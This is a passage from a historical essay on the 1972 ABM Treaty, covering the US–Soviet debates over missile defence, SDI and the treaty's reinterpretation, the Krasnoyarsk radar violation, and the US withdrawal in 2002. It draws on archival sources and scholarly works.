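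The ABM Treaty had no expiry date. Under Article XV, either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had "jeopardized its supreme interests". It had to describe those events, but it did not need the other country or a court to agree. Building a national defence would take much longer than six months, so the limits on radars gave the other side more warning than the notice did. A country that kept to those limits until it gave notice would still be years away from a nationwide defence when its withdrawal took effect.

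## Whether the treaty was restraint or concession, 1972–1983

The American officials who supported the ABM Treaty disagreed about what it was for. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, and William Rogers, the secretary of state, thought that ABM systems made war more likely whoever owned them. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, thought that the United States would one day build far better systems than the Soviet Union, and wanted to keep the Soviets from getting ahead in the meantime. Smith saw the treaty as restraint by both countries, while Laird saw it as a temporary concession, worth making only until American technology and politics improved.

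### Gains and losses in 1972

Kissinger's briefing notes listed the hostile questions his office expected from Congress. Critics would complain that the treaty left the country with a "worthless ICBM defense and useless Washington defense that no one wants". They would say that the missile freeze accepted Soviet superiority, because the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in missile numbers. They might add that Washington had nothing left to trade in the next round of talks except its aircraft in Europe and its allies' forces.

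The office wanted officials to answer by comparing the agreements with what would happen without them. Congress would not pay for all of Safeguard "under any circumstances", and tended to support even a four-site version only as a bargaining chip. The office claimed that the Soviet Union, meanwhile, was in full production of both interceptors and missiles. Limiting Soviet interceptors would ensure that American missiles could reach their targets, which the office considered as important as protecting those missiles from a first strike.

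| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up | A national ABM system that Congress was unlikely to fund | The option of a national ABM system, and growth in missile numbers for five years |
| Kept | MIRVs, plans for new submarines and bombers, ABM research | The Moscow system, more and larger missiles, the right to build MIRVs |
| Feared | A Soviet defence that could stop American retaliation, and Soviet missiles that could destroy Minuteman | Better American interceptors spreading across the country, and American MIRVs |

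The United States gave up little that it was going to build. "We are stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own," the office wrote. It pointed to a new missile submarine, the B-1 bomber and a plan to arm about 280 B-52 bombers with up to 20 short-range missiles each, and asked Congress to support its continuing programmes. The office was answering people who feared a Soviet lead, so it had reason to make the American sacrifice look small. Still, Safeguard was the only major American programme the agreements cut back.

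Soviet leaders could have told their own sceptics something similar. According to Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, they had argued fiercely in the late 1960s and early 1970s over the missiles they had built during the previous decade, which sat in weak silos and were useful mainly for striking first. They decided to replace many of them with MIRVed missiles in stronger silos, to have a force able to retaliate. The Interim Agreement froze launchers but not warheads, so it left this plan intact.

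### Stability or advantage

Smith and his colleague Raymond Garthoff thought that neither country could escape mutual vulnerability and that both should stop trying. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had criticised Sentinel in 1968, made the same case for the treaty. In *Future Forces and Future Policies*, Garwin (1973) wrote that the treaty recognised a technical reality, since neither country could defend its population or industry and trying to was counterproductive. He noted that, because it allowed at most six radar complexes around a capital, an attacker could destroy the defence as well as overwhelm it.

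Political scientists later developed this idea into a general theory, the theory of the nuclear revolution. Under this theory, once two countries can each absorb a first strike and still retaliate, extra weapons gain neither of them anything, and a sensible government stops competing. On this view, signing the ABM Treaty was the rational choice for both enemies.

The historian John Maurer found a different motive in the Nixon administration's records. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), he writes that Laird and Packard counted on American strengths in precision manufacturing, electronics and computing. After Safeguard survived the Senate by one vote in August 1969, they decided that Congress would not fund all twelve sites soon, and began to favour a strict limit that would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress allowed the United States.

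In 1970, when senators seemed more willing to pay for defences around missile fields, Laird and Packard regretted the offer to limit each side to defending its capital. Their regret was one source of the American demand for four sites to the Soviet Union's one. They later proposed putting several short-range interceptors beside every American missile silo, which would have required thousands of interceptors and hundreds of radars, while the Soviet Union could still defend only its capital. Nixon and Kissinger thought Moscow would never agree to anything but equality.

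Laird and Packard got an American site, continued testing and research, and a right to withdraw, which Smith's side and the Soviet delegation thought unnecessary. Maurer argues that the compromise worked because Smith's camp wanted limits immediately, while Laird's wanted to keep the chance to build a better system later. In June 1972 Laird told senators that the Pentagon would "vigorously pursue a comprehensive ABM technology program".

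Maurer extends the argument to offensive weapons in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) and *Competitive Arms Control* (2022). In his account, the United States would accept an equal or even smaller number of launchers and then compete in accuracy and warheads, where it expected to win. Laird told Nixon that the United States could make Minuteman more accurate "at a very small price" because its technology was so far ahead. Cameron, in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), similarly argues that in the 1980s and early 1990s Washington used the language of stability to tip the nuclear balance in its favour.

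In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green explains why a government might prefer this kind of race. He argues that the Soviet Union could extract huge resources from its economy and build weapons in large numbers. The United States was better at technology, but Congress limited what it could spend on quantity. A cap on the number of weapons therefore suited Washington, so long as it did not restrict their quality.

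Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) debated Green's book in *Roundtable XXIII-11*. Vipin Narang, who admired it, summed up the logic as "If one has a qualitative advantage, parity is your best friend." Charles Glaser, who helped develop the theory Green attacks, was not persuaded that the policy had been so coherent. He noted that the officials in Green's documents wanted accurate weapons to hit more Soviet targets, or because the United States was ahead. They seldom calculated how many Soviet weapons would survive an attack and hit American cities, or asked how Moscow would respond.

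Glaser also offered a more ordinary reason why the agreements did not limit MIRVs. The Senate had to ratify any treaty, and officials believed it would want the Joint Chiefs' support. Smith recalled that the two countries' military leaders had a common interest in "letting MIRV run free", which did much to spoil the chances of a ban. Garthoff reported that Kissinger chose to limit ABM systems but not MIRVs because of "what the traffic would bear" politically. If so, MIRVs were left out partly to win the Pentagon's consent. Green answered that in thousands of declassified documents he had found little sign of such military pressure, but many civilian leaders who themselves wanted the weapons.

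The records leave little doubt that Laird and Packard wanted an advantage. But Nixon rejected their most lopsided proposal and signed equal limits, so the records do not show that the treaty as a whole was designed to give the United States an advantage. Kissinger wanted a mix of equality and advantage. In May 1969 he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

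### Warheads and war plans after 1972

If both governments had fully accepted mutual vulnerability, they would have had little reason to keep adding warheads after 1972, and less to aim them at each other's missiles. They did both. The table multiplies the Soviet missiles in Podvig's archival data by the number of separately aimed warheads that each type carried:

| | 1972 | 1980 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
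| Soviet ICBMs | 1,293 | 1,398 | 1,397 |
| Warheads on them | 1,293 | about 5,450 | about 6,100 |

The 1972 figure is lower than the 1,618 launchers in the Interim Agreement because Podvig leaves out older missiles and the agreement also counted silos under construction. The number of missiles barely changed, while the number of warheads rose to nearly five times its 1972 level.

The United States deployed MIRVed missiles first. By the mid-1970s it had finished deploying Minuteman III, and its ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974 and soon added about 500 warheads a year. By 1980 it had roughly two and a half times as many warheads on land-based missiles as the United States, though the United States still had more strategic warheads overall, counting those on submarines and bombers.

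This was a poor result for anyone who had expected American technology to win the warhead race. A Wilson Center working paper, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, argues that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop MIRVs, and that this mistake also damaged détente. The critics Kissinger's office expected in 1972 were right that the Soviet Union, with its larger missiles, could catch up.

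In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time, Kissinger later explained why the United States had gone ahead with MIRVs. During the Vietnam War, he wrote, they were the only funded offensive programme the United States had to answer the Soviet build-up. The administration also doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and Moscow had ignored its hints about a ban. He did not mention Soviet missile defences among his reasons, so a treaty limiting them was unlikely to stop the programme.

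Both countries also continued to prepare attacks on each other's forces. Kissinger argued that weapons able to destroy hardened targets would make American nuclear threats more credible. Officials under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter planned limited strikes that might stop short of all-out war. Fiona Cunningham, another contributor to the roundtable, found no sign that these officials had explained why Soviet leaders would back down while still able to destroy a handful of American cities.

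The United States even tracked the weapons that were supposed to make Soviet retaliation certain. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Green describe how American intelligence learned to find missile submarines and mobile missiles, with more success than most analysts had thought possible. The ABM Treaty protected retaliation by limiting interceptors, but it left each country free to track the other's submarines and mobile missiles.

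Glaser accepted much of this evidence, though "somewhat reluctantly" because it contradicted his own earlier work. For much of the Cold War, Soviet submarines had been more vulnerable than the unclassified literature suggested. He thought the Soviet Union could still have retaliated massively, because its ICBMs were hard to destroy in the years when its submarines were easiest to find. The theory of the nuclear revolution therefore describes the outcome fairly well, since neither side escaped vulnerability, but it describes American policy badly, because Washington spent heavily trying to escape it.

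### Whether Moscow believed in mutual vulnerability

By the mid-1970s many Americans suspected that the Soviet Union had signed the treaty without accepting the reasoning behind it. In 1976 a panel called Team B reviewed American intelligence on Soviet forces and concluded that the official estimates understated the threat. In 1977 its leader, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, published *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War* in the magazine *Commentary*. Government analysts moved towards his view. In an estimate of early 1978, they wrote that the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

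Pipes and his allies inferred Soviet aims largely from military writings and the scale of the missile programme. In a 1978 article, Garthoff, who had spent two and a half years negotiating with Soviet officials, criticised this way of estimating intentions. He thought those alarmed about Soviet plans overlooked how uncertain any nuclear attack would be.

The dispute extended to Soviet civil defence. Some argued that if Moscow planned to evacuate its cities, it might expect to survive a war. Thomas Downey, a Democratic congressman, replied in 1979 that emptying the cities would warn the United States and ruin any surprise attack. In 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* said that only nuclear war could settle the dispute, because Soviet leaders disclosed so little and each side could cite plenty of quotations and statistics.

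Documents that became available after the Cold War have settled part of the dispute. Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. American intelligence had estimated that half the warheads from the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. The figure in Soviet flight tests was about 400 metres, over a shorter distance than in a real attack. The difference matters because a warhead has to explode very close to a strong silo to destroy the missile inside.

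In 1981 American analysts thought that a well-executed Soviet attack, with two warheads for each silo, could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union was barely able to do this in 1991. Analysts had also thought that Soviet silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more. The strongest silos were built to withstand 1,500, and in 1979 about 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150.

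Podvig infers Soviet aims from what the engineers worked on. They tried to make missiles that could launch after a nuclear attack on their silos, and spent years on mobile missiles, which are hard to find. They also developed a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate, but the government did not deploy it on the missiles of that period. A government preparing a first strike would probably have deployed the accurate warhead and put less work into surviving an attack. Senior Soviet officers interviewed in the early 1990s also denied that they had sought the ability to win a nuclear war. The officers had reason to present themselves as peaceful, but the test data and silo figures come from records the government kept for its own use.

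This evidence counts heavily against Pipes's claim that Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, but it does not show that Soviet leaders were content with mutual vulnerability. Podvig himself says that they sought some advantage, or at least parity, and he attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the arms industry. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There*, a 2017 article on Soviet reactions to American weapons, Green and Long drew attention to Soviet worries that the United States was eroding the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate.

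A government can believe in retaliation and still doubt that its own retaliatory force is safe. That doubt gives it a reason to build more warheads, which can look to its rival like preparation for a first strike. This explanation fits the Soviet record better than either a plan to win a nuclear war or a calm acceptance of the balance. It also helps to explain why American planners, who had similar worries about Minuteman, interpreted the Soviet programme as they did.

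### Defences and offensive weapons

Neither country built a nationwide defence between 1972 and 1983, but in the first few years the treaty was only one of the reasons. Kissinger's office had promised "important operating experience" from the American site near Grand Forks, but the site was fully operational for only about four months, from 1 October 1975 to 10 February 1976. The House Appropriations Committee had voted to close it before it was finished. American officials had described the Soviet Union as being in full production, but it stopped well short of the number of interceptors it was allowed around Moscow. Cost and doubts about whether the systems worked would have restrained both governments for a while even without a treaty.

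The late 1970s were a harder test, because many Americans now believed that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the Minuteman force. Kissinger's office had thought the United States might leave the treaty in that situation. Instead it stayed in and responded with the MX, a large new ICBM, and the Trident II submarine missile. The treaty probably had some part in that choice, since defending the silos properly would have meant abandoning it. But Congress might have refused to fund the interceptors anyway, as it had with Safeguard.

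The treaty also gave each government some assurance about the other's future defences, chiefly by limiting radars. In the 1960s the Pentagon had planned for Soviet defences that mostly did not exist, and it now had less reason to do so. It is therefore reasonable to claim that the treaty prevented a race in defences, if that means a race both sides feared rather than one already fully under way.

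The claim that the treaty slowed the race in offensive weapons is much weaker. Burr records that Kissinger told Congress it would reduce the incentive to build such weapons, but over the next thirteen years the Soviet Union added almost 5,000 warheads to its ICBMs.

Supporters can reply that the increase would have been greater without the treaty. In 1974, American intelligence's highest projection for the mid-1980s was 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads, more than twice the 6,100 that the Soviet Union deployed. But Podvig found that Soviet planners had settled on a target of 6,200 to 6,500 during their internal debate around the time of the negotiations, and he attributes the limit to domestic constraints such as the cost of converting silos. The gap between projection and deployment therefore mostly reflects an error in the American forecast. Soviet planners might still have set a higher target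 if they had expected to face twelve Safeguard sites, as McNamara's reasoning implies.

The treaty may have made the new warheads more dangerous in one respect. A country attacking a large missile defence has to use many of its warheads to exhaust the interceptors. The treaty left almost no interceptors, so an attacker could aim more of its warheads at missile silos. By the early 1980s American officials worried most about the safety of their own silos, which the treaty barely allowed them to protect.

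## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the dispute over the treaty's meaning, 1983–1993

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", as Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reported. He wanted to protect people rather than missile silos. The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars.

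SDI's engineers studied lasers, particle beams and small rockets, many of which would have to be in orbit. A weapon in orbit might hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads and decoys, so one shot could replace many interceptors. But Article V of the ABM Treaty banned space-based ABM systems, so SDI challenged the treaty's rules as well as its reasoning.

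### The moral case for a shield

Reagan reasoned that if deterrence failed, firing back would kill tens of millions of Soviet civilians without saving Americans from the warheads already on their way. He asked whether it would not be better "to save lives than to avenge them". In its official case for SDI, published by the Reagan Library (2025), his administration argued that effective defences would be a safer way to prevent war than the threat of instant retaliation.

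Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and he saw missile defence as insurance for both countries once they had disarmed. It would protect them against a cheat who had hidden a few missiles, or against a ruler such as Libya's Muammar Gaddafi. He admitted in the speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive, and he later offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union.

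Brennan had made much of this case in 1969. It is a strong objection to making mutual vulnerability permanent, because it holds even if deterrence is unlikely to fail soon. A small yearly risk of war becomes a large one over a century, and the war would kill people who never chose the policy.

But the argument works only if the defence is good enough to replace retaliation. A country whose defence let some missiles through would still have to threaten the enemy's cities. Under Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, officials described SDI mainly as a way to strengthen deterrence. Bush's defence secretary, Richard Cheney, said the original idea had been "oversold". The system they now had in mind would not remove the need to threaten cities, so it lacked the moral advantage Reagan had promised.

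### If both sides had a near-perfect defence

The political scientist Charles Glaser argued in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (*International Security*, 1984) that both countries might have been less safe even if the technology had worked.

Suppose that countries A and B each have 10,000 warheads and a defence that stops 99.9 per cent of them. An all-out attack would land ten warheads. Ten cities might be destroyed, but the country would probably survive. Then A's engineers find a trick that reduces B's defence to 95 per cent:

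| | Warheads that reach A | Warheads that reach B |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both defences stop 99.9 per cent | 10 | 10 |
| A's stops 99.9 per cent, B's stops 95 per cent | 10 | 500 |

McNamara had thought that about 400 large warheads would destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. A could now do that to B without being destroyed itself. If both countries had started without a defence and A had learned to stop 5 per cent of B's 10,000 warheads, 9,500 would still arrive and nothing important would have changed.

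Glaser mainly argued that mutual vulnerability is hard to upset when both arsenals are large, whereas a small improvement in offensive technology could upset a world of near-perfect defences. Each government would therefore have strong reasons to look for such an improvement and to fear that its rival had already found one. Neither could be sure how well its own untried shield would work. Glaser also expected conventional war between the superpowers to become more likely once they no longer feared it would turn nuclear. That mattered to Western Europe, which relied on American nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet armies.

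The danger is smaller if both sides also cut their arsenals. If A and B had only 100 warheads each, the same trick would let five hit B instead of perhaps none. That would be a catastrophe, but B would survive and could still retaliate, if weakly. Reagan's two aims, a shield and deep cuts in weapons, therefore depended on each other, and he could not achieve the cuts without Soviet agreement.

### The danger on the way, and Nitze's conditions

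Two countries, A and B, would be unlikely to finish their shields at the same time. If A finished five years before B, only A could strike first during those years and expect to stop most of the retaliation. B's leaders could foresee this while A was still building. They might add missiles or prepare to destroy A's satellites, and in a crisis they might fire before the shield was complete. A's good intentions would not remove the danger, because B could not rely on them lasting.

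The United States led in computers and sensors, so Soviet leaders had reason to expect to be in B's position. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned that if the United States built a defence, his country would have to build up its offensive forces and add its own defences.

Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the ABM Treaty and now advised Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, tried to make the transition safer. In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985 he said that the United States should deploy a defence only if it was effective and met two further conditions:

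- It had to survive an attack on itself. Otherwise, as Time reported him saying, the defences would be tempting targets.
- It had to be cheaper to expand than the offensive weapons needed to defeat it, so that the other side would have no incentive to add more.

A shield in orbit was particularly vulnerable because its satellites would follow predictable paths over enemy territory. If B could shoot them down at the start of a war, A's shield would be useful only if A struck first, which would give both sides a reason to strike early.

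The cost condition turned McNamara's cost-exchange ratio into a test for deployment. A defence that passed it would remove one of the main arguments for the ABM Treaty, but it would still be dangerous for one side to finish its defence first.

Supporters of SDI disliked the conditions. Daniel Graham, a retired general who ran the pro-defence group High Frontier, claimed that Nitze had written them to kill the programme. General William Burns, who had served on one of Nitze's negotiating teams, replied that they would kill only "an early, imprudent deployment", according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. Both may have been right, since nothing SDI had produced came close to meeting the conditions.

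Nitze also proposed that the two countries cut offensive weapons for ten years, then bring in non-nuclear defences together, and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. Kenneth Dam, Shultz's deputy, privately doubted that the government could reconcile SDI with deep cuts. In a personal note that the State Department has published, he called both "articles of faith with the President" and complained that officials below him could not deal with such a basic question.

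A missile defence becomes more effective as the opposing arsenal shrinks. A defence able to stop 1,000 warheads would stop a tenth of a force of 10,000 but half of a force of 2,000. Soviet leaders therefore would not agree to deep cuts until they knew what defences the United States would build.

### Two readings of the treaty

The official American view had always been that the treaty banned developing and testing any space-based ABM system, whatever technology it used. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" testing and development based on new physical concepts. People called this new interpretation the broad reading and the traditional one the narrow reading.

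The dispute began with Article II, which defined ABM systems as "currently" consisting of interceptors, launchers and radars. On the narrow reading, the list only gave examples, so a laser that shot down missiles was also an ABM system and Article V banned it from space. On this reading, Agreed Statement D, which covered systems using other physical principles, applied to lasers at fixed sites on land, which a country could test but not deploy.

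On the broad reading, the list of interceptors, launchers and radars defined an ABM system, so Article V covered only those components and Agreed Statement D was the only rule for everything else. Because the statement referred to systems "created" in the future and required agreement only on limiting them, a country could, on this reading, develop and test them anywhere.

| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
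|---|---|---|
| Testing an anti-missile laser at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing an anti-missile laser in space | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploying an anti-missile laser | Banned unless both countries agreed | Banned unless both countries agreed |

The broad reading would have undone much of the treaty's protection against breakout. A country could have tested a complete space-based system, put its parts into production and only then given six months' notice of withdrawal.

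Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for the broad reading after about two and a half weeks of study. He said Soviet negotiators had resisted American proposals to limit future systems. Senator Pete Wilson of California read the secret record and agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*, Wilson said American negotiators had tried to get Moscow to accept the narrow reading, failed, and then told the Senate they had succeeded.

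The surviving record mostly contradicts this claim. In September 1971 Sidney Graybeal asked the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov whether the draft of Article V covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. That December Garthoff proposed the word "currently" so that the definition would include future systems. Soviet resistance concerned the deployment of new technologies at fixed sites. These accounts come from American notes, which do not prove what Soviet leaders understood. But Akhromeyev published the narrow reading in *Pravda* in June 1985, four months before McFarlane spoke.

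The Senate had also heard the narrow reading in 1972. Laird told senators in writing that the ban on space-based systems covered lasers, and James Buckley cited that ban as one reason he voted against the treaty. Almost every American negotiator rejected Sofaer's view. Nitze was the exception, and he came to think the broad reading was legally defensible but unwise to adopt.

The day after the broadcast, Nitze told McFarlane in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the traditional, narrow reading left enough room for SDI's planned five-year, $26 billion programme. He added that Congress and America's allies would object to a change the government did not yet need. Within days, Reagan compromised by declaring the broad reading justified but keeping SDI's tests within the narrow one.

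Congress did not want to rely on his restraint. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) describes how Sam Nunn and other senators from both parties obtained the negotiating record after months of pressure. Nunn, a Democrat who became chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1987, concluded that Sofaer was wrong and warned Reagan of a constitutional confrontation. If a president could reinterpret a treaty after the Senate had approved it, the Senate's approval would mean little.

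In late 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and it renewed the restriction each year. In 1988 the Senate approved a new treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but required presidents to interpret it as the executive and the Senate both understood it at the time. Congress enforced the ABM Treaty against an American president, which the Standing Consultative Commission had no power to do.

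### Reykjavik

Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Three months earlier he had written to Gorbachev with an offer based on Nitze's plan. For five years, both countries would only research, develop and test missile defences. A country that then wanted to deploy them would have to offer to share the benefits, provided that both agreed to eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles. If they could not agree within two years, either could deploy on six months' notice.

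Nitze and Akhromeyev negotiated through the first night. At about 3 a.m., Akhromeyev returned from consulting Gorbachev and accepted equal final limits on long-range weapons, instead of equal cuts that would have preserved Soviet advantages. The two sides also came close to agreeing to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. On the second day, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating ballistic missiles, and even all nuclear weapons, within ten years.

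The talks failed over SDI. Gorbachev wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine tests of space-based defences to the laboratory. Reagan accepted the ten years but rejected the laboratory limit because he thought it would end the programme, which he had promised Americans he would not give up.

Both positions followed from the problem Dam had noticed. If the two countries had scrapped their missiles, Reagan would have had little to defend against except cheating and third countries, and Gorbachev would have had little to fear from a shield unless the United States deployed it before the cuts were complete. Neither leader would rely on the other's assurances about that period. They might have agreed to the deepest arms cuts ever if Reagan had accepted a limit on tests that his engineers would not need for years.

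Early in 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that an agreement on intermediate-range missiles depend on limits to SDI, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed one that December. Treaties on long-range missiles took longer because Moscow kept them tied to the ABM Treaty until September 1989.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union was breaking the treaty while Americans argued about their own compliance. According to the Heritage Foundation, an American satellite on a routine sweep in mid-1983 photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The radar stood some 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. Article VI did not allow an early-warning radar with that location and orientation.

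The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in autumn 1983. The Soviet side answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. The Americans pointed out that it closely resembled other Soviet early-warning radars and filled a gap in their coverage. Even committed supporters of the treaty, including Gerard Smith, publicly called the radar a violation.

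Nitze noticed an inconsistency in his own government's position. The exception for space-tracking radars had no qualification, so the American charge relied on reading the treaty as a whole and in light of its purpose. But the broad reading of Agreed Statement D interpreted one sentence in isolation.

The Soviet Union put the radar at Krasnoyarsk mostly to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) cites two former Soviet arms control experts, Savel'yev and Detinov, who wrote that a legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have meant harsh weather and no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site, with space tracking as the cover story.

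American intelligence reached nearly the same explanation in June 1986, in a report that stayed secret until 2000. The radar would also have been poor at guiding interceptors because it had no protection against nuclear blast, its windows were fragile, and it used a low frequency that is easily blacked out.

Soviet officials knew that their explanation was false. In December 1986 Vitalii Kataev wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI, according to the National Security Archive. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took a group from Congress to the site, where they found an unfinished shell and took over 1,000 photographs. In October Gorbachev halted construction for a year, but Shultz insisted that the radar be demolished.

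Moscow still tried to get something in return. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a November 1987 paper in which five senior Soviet officials advised continuing to press for American concessions. They also pointed to a new American radar in Greenland. According to the State Department, a Soviet negotiator informally suggested in 1988 that the two countries run the Krasnoyarsk radar together, and said that a Kremlin faction strongly opposed destroying it.

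In September 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). He also said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 paper.

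The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about cheating. The satellite found the radar about four years after construction began, but it was still years from working, so the treaty's reliance on large, slow-to-build radars gave the intended warning. But the Soviet government had knowingly broken a central rule for mere convenience, and it took six years to admit it. The commission could not make it stop. It stopped because Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range missiles and the United States would neither drop the charge nor abandon the ABM Treaty over it.

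Satellites were less useful for judging what a building could do. The Pentagon had claimed that lasers at the Sary Shagan test range could attack satellites. When Velikhov brought American scientists there in July 1989, they found old lasers about as powerful as ordinary industrial ones. The Soviet leadership had refused to open the site two years earlier, partly because its staff feared that visitors would see how outdated the equipment was.

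### Why the treaty survived

Détente, which had helped to produce the ABM Treaty, collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Senate never approved SALT II. But the ABM Treaty was permanent, so it remained in force without the two hostile governments having to renew it. A leader who wanted to end it would have had to answer to allies and, in the United States, to Congress. Even the conservative leaders Margaret Thatcher of Britain and Helmut Kohl of West Germany criticised the broad reading.

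The treaty also did little to hold back SDI. Ashton Carter, a physicist who studied the programme's classified test plans, concluded that engineers could answer every open question about feasibility while keeping to the narrow reading. In 1987 Nitze found no persuasive evidence that a worthwhile system could be ready by 1994. He also thought the broad reading would not have helped the small rocket interceptors that the Pentagon hoped to put in orbit first, because they were still interceptors.

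Soviet leaders valued the treaty more after 1983 because it was their best legal argument against SDI. They could hardly use that argument while violating the treaty themselves with the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Shevardnadze told parliament that by giving up the radar "we are saving the ABM treaty". According to Velikhov, the Soviets had also rejected a similar weapon of their own, space-based interceptors that Chelomey proposed to Brezhnev in the 1970s and a commission turned down after a heated debate.

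So no government with a working defence had yet tested the treaty. The Center for History and New Media puts spending on SDI at more than $60 billion by the end of the century, without an operable system. That total must include the programmes that succeeded SDI. In 1993 President Bill Clinton's defence secretary, Les Aspin, renamed the SDI office and shifted most of its effort to defence against shorter-range missiles. The administration also returned to the narrow reading of the treaty that year.

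## Withdrawal and the return of nationwide defences, 1993–2026

The ABM Treaty had never defined a "strategic" missile, which became a problem as the United States turned towards defences against shorter-range missiles. The Clinton administration was developing interceptors to protect troops and allies, and Russia wanted a clear line between these and defences against long-range missiles.

After almost four years of talks, the two governments signed several agreements in New York on 26 September 1997. Some settled which countries had inherited the treaty from the Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service, and others separated the defences the treaty restricted from those it allowed. A country could build a defence with slower interceptors if it never tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometres. ICBM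 warheads arrive faster than that, at nearly 7 kilometres a second.

The administration planned to ask the Senate to approve these agreements as amendments to the treaty. A group of Republicans led by Jesse Helms opposed any limit on American missile defences, and the Senate never approved the agreements.

### Why American support faded

The case for the treaty assumed a rival that could add enough warheads to cancel any defence. McNamara had admitted in 1966 that China could not yet do this, and in the late 1990s North Korea and Iran could not either. In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. After the Cold War, Congress passed several laws that set policy and provided money for defending American territory against such countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025). Clinton began a programme of ground-based interceptors, but in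 September 2000 he left the decision to deploy them to his successor.

A North Korean leader presumably fears retaliation as much as a Soviet one did. But a president might hesitate to defend South Korea if doing so risked an American city, the same doubt Gastil had raised about Berlin. A small defence might remove that hesitation without threatening Russia's ability to retaliate.

The end of the Soviet Union further weakened the case for the treaty, which was a bargain between enemies who each feared a first strike. President George W. Bush used both arguments when he gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. In the remarks reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, he called deterrence by retaliation a "grim theory" from a time of hostility that had passed. He said that the greatest threats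 now came from terrorists and "rogue states", and that the treaty hindered work on defences against their missiles.

The United States described the "extraordinary events" behind its withdrawal in the diplomatic notes that Article XV required. It said that unnamed states and groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles.

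### Putin's response and the end of START II

In *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defences. He worried more about a "legal vacuum" and wanted a binding agreement to cut each country's arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads.

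Putin also suggested that Russia would have been flexible about amending the treaty, but complained to the *Financial Times* that the Americans had offered nothing specific, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal*. The Bush administration had instead proposed that both countries withdraw together, which Putin refused.

The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 to little protest. Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, reported that Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, called American defences "virtual" and saw no need for an immediate response. Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, arguing that a president could not leave a treaty without Congress, but a federal court dismissed the case at the end of the year. Congress had held Reagan to the narrow reading of the treaty in the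 1980s, but it made no comparable effort to stop Bush from leaving.

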